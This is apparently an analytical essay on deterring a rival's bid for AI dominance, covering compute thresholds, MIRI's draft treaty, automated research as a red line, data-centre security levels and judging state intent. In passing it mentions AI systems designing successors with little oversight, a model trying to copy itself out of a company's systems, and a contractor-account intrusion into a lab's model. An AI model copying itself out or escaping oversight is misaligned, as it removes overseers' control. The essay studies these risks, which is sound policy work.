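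Outside observers can estimate a site's computing power and still be unsure who uses it. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Omaha has the computing power of 199,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), runs on 237 megawatts and cost $9 billion. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative". Knowing who owns a site may not identify its user either, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI.

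Electricity use is also becoming a worse guide to computing power. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach the equivalent of 904,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2028, using 395 megawatts. By then, its computing power would have grown about 4.5-fold, but its electricity supply by only two thirds. A deterrer that set its trigger at, say, 300 megawatts would have to keep lowering it to forbid the same amount of computing.

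Any trigger based on size alone would raise a false alarm when a company expanded to serve more customers. Tracking a site's power use over time could reduce these errors, because it may distinguish development from deployment, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A long training run can keep its chips busy day and night, while customers mostly use AI when they are awake. But an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work. Reinforcement learning also makes the two patterns more alike, because the model spends much of that stage of training producing answers, as it does for customers. A foreign government would also need detailed readings from the site or its electricity supplier.

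Suppliers' records could help expose an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that the companies selling these components publish some information and could disclose more in private. These records show what a customer has bought, but someone has to enter the data centre to learn what the customer computes with it.

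### MIRI's draft treaty

In its critique of MAIM, MIRI called for red lines early enough to monitor. Its Technical Governance Team developed the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

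The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications) and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would have covered some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would also require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility.

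The hardware limit is low enough to make cheating slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. More chips would take proportionally less time, which gives the times in this table. The difficulty ratings are MIRI's.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | likely to be challenging | 2 years |
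| 100 | may start to become quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | likely relatively easy | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | easy | 3 hours |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks, and MIRI is unsure whether anyone would find it. A cluster of 100,000 would be easy to find but could break the limit in an afternoon, much too fast for satellites to help. One such run would not necessarily be a disaster, because MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level it expects to be dangerous with current methods. A violator would need far more computation to get well beyond that level.

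The treaty relies on monitoring large sites from inside. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's account. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, which would prevent large-scale training but still allow deployment. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

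Governments would track chips from the factory to find hidden clusters. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the process requires. Without a treaty, Washington could probably get these companies' records more easily than Beijing could. The treaty would also offer whistleblowers asylum and allow up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected sites in each country every year. But the treaty's Executive Council must unanimously approve each challenge inspection, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

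A violator might also spread a training run over many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this evasion. Under the draft treaty, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are, but someone has to discover that they are working together.

Better methods would gradually weaken the limits too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To prevent this, the treaty also restricts research into better AI methods. A state that sets its own trigger on the size of training runs has the same problem and, without a ban on research, would have to keep lowering the threshold.

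Article XII, on "Protective Actions", lets a member state act against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, if it has credible evidence that they are carrying out forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence or imminently intend to. The state may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is over. The state must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

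Under Article II, members are to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a state that finds a forbidden run does not have to prove what the developer wanted before attacking. This avoids a difficult argument about intent, but it treats a careless company the same way as a government seeking dominance. The Executive Council reviews each action, but the draft does not require its approval in advance. A state that misread the evidence might therefore bomb a data centre before the Council reviewed the decision, and the victim might not accept that the promise against retaliation applied.

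Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A state could threaten to enforce the same limits without a treaty, but it would have no declared sites, no inspectors and no promise from the rival not to retaliate.

### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja place their main example of a red line much later, at fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. They do so partly because they consider it the most plausible path to dominance. Critics point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AIs improved themselves could increase its research effort enough to leave its rivals far behind.

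They also consider automated research a plausible way to lose control of AI, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight. A deterrer that fears conquest and one that fears an accident can therefore use the same trigger, and most other AI work doesn't set it off.

The great weakness of a trigger set on automated research is that the research is hard to detect from outside. A fleet of AI researchers consists of running models, so it may look like a service for customers. Its experiments use the same chips as experiments designed by people. The difference is that AI chooses the experiments and writes the code. Evidence of this is in computer logs, internal messages and the working habits of the staff, and even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, had trouble interpreting such evidence.

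MIRI's treaty would enforce its restrictions on research largely by keeping track of researchers. Officials would interview them and monitor where they worked, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations. The method is practical because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A project that had automated its research would need fewer researchers, so monitoring them would provide less evidence as the project became more dangerous.

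### What AI researchers think of the line

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers whether red lines for automated research were a good idea. They defined red lines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the interviewees were divided on red lines. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

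The central difficulty is that, as a forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a laboratory might pass the threshold harmlessly or become dangerous while staying below it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern but hard to measure. The interviewers also asked some participants about a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A laboratory could comply with this precise-sounding rule by telling an employee to approve every change the AI proposed.

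They also disagreed about timing. One participant thought that a line could hold back useful work if set too early and would not help when people needed it if set too late. Another expected that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" later. In defense of red lines, a former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Everyone can see what a crude rule is, even though it may be wrong in many cases.

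The sample was small and not random, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, and the field has moved quickly since. But the problem of specifying the line does not depend on how many people raised it. It is more serious for a deterrer, which may attack in response to a false alarm, than for a regulator, which can rewrite a bad rule afterwards.

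The interviews also suggest that outsiders may see less of the most advanced systems. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping models internal were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up scarce computing power.

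Participants who knew the Chinese AI community reported that people in it commonly doubted AI could improve itself explosively. Field and colleagues treat this evidence as speculative because so few people provided it. If Chinese leaders share the doubt, they may see no reason to use automated research as a trigger. They might also see an American threat against such research as an American excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

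### Small steps towards automation

Seventeen of the interviewees described a gradual path to research automation, and Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages. AI tools first make researchers faster, then AI handles parts of a project under human direction, and eventually it carries out whole research cycles unaided. Many participants thought that coming up with good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

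Four of Field and colleagues' interviewees proposed tracking this progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone. They described a path from software tasks of one or two hours, the level at the time, to research projects of 40 hours or more. One company researcher assumed that the length was doubling about every four months and guessed that 40 hours was perhaps five doublings away. On those figures, AI would reach 40-hour projects in about 20 months.

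A deterrer could set its threshold at 40 hours, but a model that manages 40 is only slightly better than one that manages 35. Neither number measures how much of its research a laboratory has handed over to AI. Progress of this kind is steady, so there is no sudden event for a deterrer to use as a trigger.

This is why MIRI expects salami slicing. If AI speeds up research a little more with each new model, no single model gives the deterrer a good reason to attack. A simple calculation shows how much a rival could gain this way. Suppose that AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

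1 / (1 − *f*).

If human labor were the only limit on speed, research would go twice as fast when AI did half the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Real gains would be smaller, since experiments also take time and computing power. Even so, a laboratory could get most of the benefit of automation while leaving a few tasks to people, and it could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. Laboratories would also be most tempted by the later steps, because going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed of research, while going from 50% to 55% raises it by only about 11%.

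The political scientist Dan Altman, whose work includes *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), has studied how challengers exploit red lines that are imprecise or incomplete. An imprecise line leaves room to argue about whether an act has crossed it. A ban on "fully autonomous" research is imprecise because it does not specify how much a person has to do. An incomplete line leaves some routes to the same goal uncovered. If the deterrer forbids a fleet of thousands of AI researchers, the rival could divide the work among several companies with smaller fleets, or move some of it to an allied country.

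A challenger can also count on the deterrer's reluctance to act. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), observes that leaders dislike rigid commitments to retaliate, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. Attacking a foreign laboratory because its AI had gone from doing 80% of the research to 85% would be hard to justify to allies or voters.

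Hendrycks and Khoja would escalate interventions gradually as concern grows, so that the rival learns it has gone too far even if nobody specified the line beforehand. Small acts of sabotage suit a rival's small steps better than a single threat of war does. But the deterrer still has to notice each step, and the rival has to understand what the sabotage was for, which it can't do if a covert attack looks like an ordinary computer fault.

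### How much time there would be

The value of this red line also depends on how long automated research would take to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Abecassis fears a process of days to weeks. In his essay, Abecassis gives no figure and warns only that the process might move too quickly for others to identify it and respond. Jason Ross Arnold also raises poor visibility and sudden advances in his critique of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time for sabotage.

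MIRI's later work is closer to their estimate than the dispute suggests. Scher and colleagues, including Abecassis, write in the treaty paper that automated research might produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years".

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed differed widely on how quickly it would happen, so a deterrer has no agreed figure to plan with.

Even a process lasting months could leave a deterrer with little time. Suppose it takes six months, and a foreign government needs three to notice it and one to confirm the evidence and agree on a response. That would leave two months for sabotage, and by then the rival's research would be moving faster than ever. If the first attempt caused a delay of only a few weeks, there might not be time for many more.

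Hendrycks and Khoja accept that automated research may be too close to superintelligence for a workable red line. In that case, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

### Civilian and military AI

Earlier lines would require inspectors to examine ordinary commercial work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who also contributed to the 2025 collection, doubt that states would allow this. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where two problems combine. AI's civilian and military uses look almost the same, so an inspector needs deep access to tell them apart. AI is also part of so many weapons and industries that such access would reveal secrets about all of them.

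Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because states keep it in dedicated facilities. International inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn very little about the country's conventional forces. To verify limits on an advanced AI model, they would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owners used it. A rival could use that information to find military weaknesses or copy valuable products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states would lose more from openness than they would gain from restraint, and that they would compete in secret even when a limit would benefit both sides.

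The argument applies less strongly to a limit on the amount of computing. Inspectors can count chips without reading any code, and MIRI's draft treaty limits civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. The treaty becomes more intrusive when inspectors check what the chips are doing. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give officials supervised access to all its training code and data. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's risks. Checks on automated research would expose the most information, because inspectors may have to read the next model's design to tell whether people or AIs produced it.

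Vaynman and Volpe may be too optimistic in expecting commercial incentives to keep major advances in AI relatively public. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the opposite for models with advanced coding or research skills. If those researchers are right, foreign governments will have even less information than the "dead zone" argument assumes.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could put verifiable watermarks in military systems, or run them on separate hardware and isolated networks. There is a precedent in rocketry. The United States and the Soviet Union deployed ballistic missiles and space rockets in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, which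 made the two easy to tell apart. Marking military AI could likewise help a government distinguish an armed drone from one that delivers parcels. It would do little about automated research, because a purely civilian laboratory whose AIs were building better AIs could alarm a rival just as much as a military one.

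## Triggers set on security hardening and secrecy

A deterrer can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it can find the project and damage it. Good security makes both harder, so a well-protected laboratory can become immune to the threat, whatever its reasons for the security. Security hardening could therefore become a trigger in its own right. The deterrer may fear that it will soon be unable to stop whatever the laboratory does next, even if it has no objection to guards and encryption themselves.

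Hardening can also stop a rival from copying AI research and models. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, because they expect to steal the research and put it to better use. Delaney adds that a state that can still steal models late in the race may never fall far behind, and so may see no need to attack, though he notes that China, with fewer chips, might struggle to compete even with the same models. If Mueller and Delaney are right, stopping the thefts could make an attack more likely.

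### The analogy with missile defence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. Nuclear deterrence relied on retaliation, but a country with good missile defences might have hoped to strike first and shoot down the few missiles fired back. Because such defences could make war more likely, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar formal understandings against fortifying data centres, so that each side can still disable the other's bid for dominance. They think fortification would be a bad investment, but they still want these understandings because rumours of it could be enough to frighten a rival.

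Hardening a data centre against attack looks like a bad investment. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to bury it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be a serious engineering problem, and rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it afterwards.

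The delay may matter more than the extra cost. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years, at least three years longer. If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow roughly 35-fold in those three years. A bunker designed to match the largest ordinary site would therefore be far behind when it opened, and Hendrycks and colleagues think even a tenfold expansion underground would be prohibitively difficult.

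Mueller doubts that the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Americans remained vulnerable to Soviet missiles mainly because physics makes missile defence hard, and much less because they wanted to be vulnerable. With AI, the United States would have to choose to be vulnerable and persuade the private companies that own most of its AI infrastructure to accept this. That infrastructure is large and has enough spare parts and duplicate sites to be hard to disable anyway.

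Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, that protection can make both sides safer. The two lessons are compatible, because protecting the weapons needed for retaliation made a first strike pointless, while protecting a whole country against retaliation could make one tempting. A hardened data centre could resemble either case, depending on what the AI inside can do. If advantages from AI arrive gradually, as Mazarr expects, the data centre is one more protected asset. If the project is about to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, protection may be all the owner still needs to get it.

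### Keeping out terrorists but not superpowers

A company with a model that could help design a pathogen has to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing it, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. So it limits who can reach the weights, watches its staff for disloyalty, and secures its phones and office messages. Foreign spies rely on the same phones, messages and employees. As the company secures them, a foreign government loses some of the evidence it used to judge whether the project was dangerous, and may also lose a quiet way of sabotaging it. If the government still wants to stop the work, it has to consider more violent methods, and it has less information to base that decision on.

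To resolve this conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to keep out well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states. They think keeping out a superpower would take years of extreme effort and cripple American companies. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers in most of these companies, which would have to remove them and move everyone else to an isolated location. That would itself raise the risk of escalation.

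Whether such a middle level exists is partly a technical matter. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five cumulative security levels by the attackers each should stop. The top three matter most here.

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | restricted access to weights, checks for insider threats, two independent layers of security |
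| SL4 | most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | special hardware for outside connections, limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL3 is nominally what Hendrycks and colleagues are asking for. Even under SL4, a superpower could probably still learn something about a project. RAND describes standard operations as ones that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 times a year, and top-priority operations as ones it can carry out a handful of times a year. A foreign project that a government was considering bombing would surely warrant a top-priority operation. SL4 would make such an operation harder, but only SL5 is meant to stop it.

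SL5 was not yet possible when RAND wrote its report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. That is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, although the companies' actual protection may fall short of that level. The essay reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

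The middle level may also be shrinking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If a criminal gang can use AI to break in as skilfully as an intelligence agency, any defence that stops the gang will also stop some of the agency's spies.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean a company cannot keep terrorists out without keeping superpowers out too. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If so, no laboratory can hide from a determined superpower, and hardening gives the superpower little reason for alarm.

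RAND's levels also measure only protection against the theft of weights. A laboratory at SL5 could still be an easy target for a missile, and its plans could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can reveal a research idea in a brief conversation or on a screen that a visitor glimpses. A foreign government might therefore stay fairly well informed about a project even if it couldn't steal the model.

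Delaney advises people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue SL5, because weaker security lets rivals see more and makes cyberattacks more effective, giving them less reason to use missiles. Those who prefer the race should, on Delaney's account, favour hardening data centres in advance, spreading training over many sites, and credibly threatening severe retaliation. Partial hardening could be worse than either course, since it might alarm a rival without stopping an attack.

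### Protection as a source of stability

Mueller starts from the position of the state that might be attacked, and asks how it could persuade others not to try. He describes three approaches, which he expects states to combine:

- **Protection** makes an attack unlikely to succeed, through active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. A state pays most of the cost in advance and has a great deal to protect, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.
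- **Retaliation** makes an attack too costly. It can rely on armed forces that a country already has, but it works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Destroying the attacker's AI projects in return may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the exchange.
- **Reassurance** makes peace more attractive than attack, through shared technology, openness, or even infrastructure deliberately left vulnerable.

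A state cannot maximize protection and vulnerability at once, but Mueller thinks the conflict is often smaller than it looks. Most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive military power, so they give a rival less reason for fear than new tanks or missiles would. He especially favors better ways of tracing cyberattacks, which he considers desirable under any of the three approaches.

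Frelinger and Mueller argue for protection in their AGI Rideout strategy, which is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want a more resilient AI industry, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. If the United States could cope with whatever a Chinese project produced, it would have less reason to attack the project and less need to decide what would justify an attack.

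Mazarr's version is harder for two states to follow at once. He recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each government's concealment would hinder the other's search for information.

Backup power, spare data centres and copies stored with allies avoid this problem because they make a project harder to destroy without making it harder to watch. A sealed laboratory could admit inspectors, which would restore some of a rival's view of the work but not its ability to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, which could in principle restore that ability, but they don't explain how two hostile governments would share one.

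### What outsiders could see

A foreign government could watch an underground data centre being built for years, but it would have much more trouble detecting stricter background checks, new rules about visitors or a shorter list of people with access to the weights. These measures may hide more of the project from it than several metres of concrete would, because they deprive it of informants.

Some parts of SL5 are visible to outsiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on requirements that laboratories have to plan years ahead, such as building facilities and choosing hardware. But the Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the standard, wants laboratories to be able to activate the full level within six months of deciding to. An outsider might therefore see a suitable building and still not know whether its owner had decided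 to activate SL5.

The rival can exploit this uncertainty by tightening security gradually, so that no single lock or background check seems worth a crisis. It can also justify every step as protection against criminals, which will often be true. Or it could leave its best-known laboratory fairly open and do its most important work in a smaller, more secure one.

False alarms are likely because many innocent laboratories have good reasons to harden their security. They want to protect commercial secrets and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also raises the possibility that a model used within a company could try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the Task Force's director, gives the Task Force's aims as preventing the accidental spread of unsafe models and containing any loss of control,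 to buy time for safety research. A deterrer that mainly fears loss of control should welcome such work, but one that mainly fears conquest might see it as a threat.

Hardening may also be a sign of capability, because some companies plan to add security as their models improve. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reported that Google DeepMind's framework recommended security of about SL4 once AI research ran mostly without people. A foreign government that saw SL4 measures at Google DeepMind might conclude that the company had automated its research. The inference is weak, because the company might have added the security early or never followed its plan, and AI Lab Watch saw little reason to think the plan credible.

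Companies also have a commercial reason to limit their security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for the models of its time and argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would pressure it to hurry. A company that adopted SL5 anyway would stand out, and a rival might suspect that a government was paying for the delay. RAND expects laboratories to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, which would strengthen that suspicion.

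### A theft and a false alarm

Suppose a criminal group uses a contractor's account to copy an American laboratory's newest model. The laboratory cuts off its contractors and reduces the number of people who can access the weights from several hundred to 30. It moves the weights to an isolated network and asks the government to help vet its staff. It keeps the theft secret to help the police catch the thieves.

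Chinese intelligence officers have been reading the laboratory's office messages. Within a month they lose that source, hear that Chinese employees no longer have access to the model, and notice American security officials visiting the building. They don't know about the theft, and these changes are consistent with a laboratory preparing a breakout, a rush to gain a decisive lead before anyone can intervene.

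Some invented numbers show how much the missing fact matters. Say the officers had put the chance of a breakout at 5%. They believe that a laboratory planning one would harden like this 90% of the time, and that any other laboratory would do so 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a breakout is now

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

If they had known about the theft, they might have expected an innocent laboratory to harden its security 80% of the time. The same calculation would then have given less than 6%, barely above their starting estimate. If Chinese spies had stolen the model, the Chinese government would have understood at once why the laboratory was hardening its security.

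The laboratory could calm Beijing by announcing the theft, but only if Beijing believed the announcement. Beijing might doubt it, because a laboratory planning a breakout would also have good reason to invent a theft.

The officers could make things worse by trying to get back into the messages. If the laboratory catches them, it will tighten security again, which they may take as further confirmation. If they also have one hidden route left into the training cluster and expect the next software update to close it, they would have to choose between sabotaging the project now, on weak evidence, and losing the chance. Beijing could ask Washington for an explanation first, but asking might reveal how much its spies knew and prompt the laboratory to close the route sooner.

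## Triggers set on declared or inferred intent

The Chinese officers in that example knew roughly what the laboratory had done but had to guess why. An intent trigger bases the threat on that motive. The deterrer would respond to a bid for dominance, regardless of the size of the data centre or the capability of the model.

"Intent" can mean the aims leaders announce in speeches and strategies, the decisions they make in private, or what foreign observers infer about those decisions from the announcements and the conduct they can see. The private decisions may not match the speeches. Suppose a president promises that American AI will rule the century, while the cabinet has agreed only to buy more software from private companies. Analysts in Beijing might infer a plan for world domination that nobody in Washington had made. A government may also have no plan at all, because it can go for years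 without discussing what it would do with a superintelligent system. American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with Iran, and they judged its ability to build a bomb separately from whether it had decided to build one.

A deterring government cannot see a rival's private decisions, so it has to set its trigger on either what the rival announces or what it infers about the rival's intent. Both governments can tell whether an announcement has met the trigger. An inference is a belief held by foreign officials, and the rival may not learn that they hold it until the sabotage begins.

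### Why a deterrer might care about intent

In 1995 the political scientist Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The same is likely true of AI. The British government would probably accept an American model but be alarmed if Russia had an equivalent one, and a trigger based only on chip counts or test scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

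MAIM's founding definition, which Mazarr quotes, refers to intent, since it describes sabotage as the response to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". "Aggressive" and "bid" both describe what a state is trying to do, although the red lines MAIM's proponents later suggested concern activities such as automated research.

A declared aim can also give the earliest warning, perhaps years before there is a data centre to attack, which leaves time for protests, sanctions and negotiation.

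A rival also has to give up less to comply with an intent trigger than with the alternatives. Critics of MAIM at RAND argued that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one that suffers an attack. Under an intent trigger, the rival could keep the whole programme and give up only the plan to use it against others. But this also makes compliance easy to fake, because the rival can quickly retract a boastful speech and carry on as before.

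The threat may also suppress the evidence it depends on. If a government knows that announcing its ambitions could bring sabotage, it will stop announcing them, and the deterrer will lose its early warning. The governments that still speak openly will tend to be careless, bluffing, or confident that nobody will dare respond.

### How states read each other's intentions

Sebastian Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argues that great powers cannot confidently judge one another's present intentions from their political systems or behaviour, and are even less sure about future intentions. Intentions are in people's heads, leaders have reasons to lie about them, and most conduct fits more than one explanation. A government that is still behind in AI, for example, might behave peacefully because it wants peace or because it is waiting to catch up.

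Rosato's argument is strongest against a state that wants to be certain about intent. A deterrer may not need certainty. It has to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify a particular response, and weak evidence might be enough for a diplomatic protest but not for a missile strike.

Some evidence of intent is also better than other evidence. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from an understanding between the two sides, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to the other state's real abilities or aims, such as a private message that the observer's spies have intercepted. A public promise to use AI peacefully is a signal, while an internal budget with no money for military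 uses is closer to an index.

An index is useful only while the other side cannot manipulate it. If a laboratory suspects that foreign spies read its office messages, it can plant reassuring ones. The deterrer then has to work out whether the laboratory knew its messages were being read.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) examines the problem from the sender's side and compares two ways to make a statement believable. Leaders can tie their hands by making a promise harmful to break, for example by committing publicly so that voters will remember. They can also sink costs by spending resources up front that they won't recover whether or not they keep the promise. Mobilising troops does some of both, because it costs money immediately and also makes fighting more attractive later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better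 on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

Fearon mainly explained how a state shows that it is willing to fight, but a state that fears sabotage of its AI project has to show that it would hold back, which is harder.

It is also unclear whether governments pay attention to such signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives and interviews to study how observers judged an opponent's intentions in three cases: Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration and the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. She compared the reasons officials gave at the time with the predictions of several theories, including the theory that observers look for costly actions.

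When judging an adversary's intentions, leaders gave great weight to vivid events, their existing beliefs and their personal impressions of the other leader. After first meeting Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought Hitler would keep his word. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrated instead on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

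If governments approach AI in the same way, a country's leader and its intelligence agencies could disagree about whether an intent trigger has been met. A president back from a friendly summit might judge that the rival wants stability, while the agencies, having counted the rival's chips, judge that it wants dominance. The agencies' estimate, though nominally about intent, would mostly measure capability.

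### Could a state prove that it would hold back?

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They assume the hardest version of the problem, in which the United States may gain a decisive strategic advantage and would have to keep its promise afterwards.

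Two problems affect almost everything a government might try. The power-shift problem is that current behaviour and penalties may mean little once AI has transformed the balance of power. A fine that would hurt the American economy today might be trivial if AI had made that economy many times larger. The type-shift problem is that a state's aims can change, whereas standard models of costly signals assume they stay the same. Elections replace presidents, and a president who sincerely wants restraint may want something else when domination becomes easy.

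Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, following Quek's earlier classification. The table has examples from both restraint and older kinds of signalling.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can later behaviour change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | a public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
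| Sunk cost | at once | no | the expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | later | no | upkeep of a military base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | at once | yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | valuable assets left with a third party |

Sunk costs work badly for promises of restraint, as a simplified version of their argument shows. Let *W* be what a state gains by avoiding a preventive attack, *T* the extra gain to an aggressive state from dominating its rivals later, and *k* the cost of the signal. A restrained state will send the signal if *k* is less than *W*, and an aggressive state will send it if *k* is less than *W* + *T*. An aggressive state will therefore send any signal that a restrained state would. If *W* is 100 and *T* is 400, the aggressive state would accept a cost of up to 500 to look harmless. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

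A penalty that applies only when a state breaks its word is more promising. If the penalty is larger than *T*, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its word. But *T* might be enormous, and the usual penalties might shrink just when they are needed. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gains from it. Other countries may have no way to punish a state that has become more powerful than all of them.

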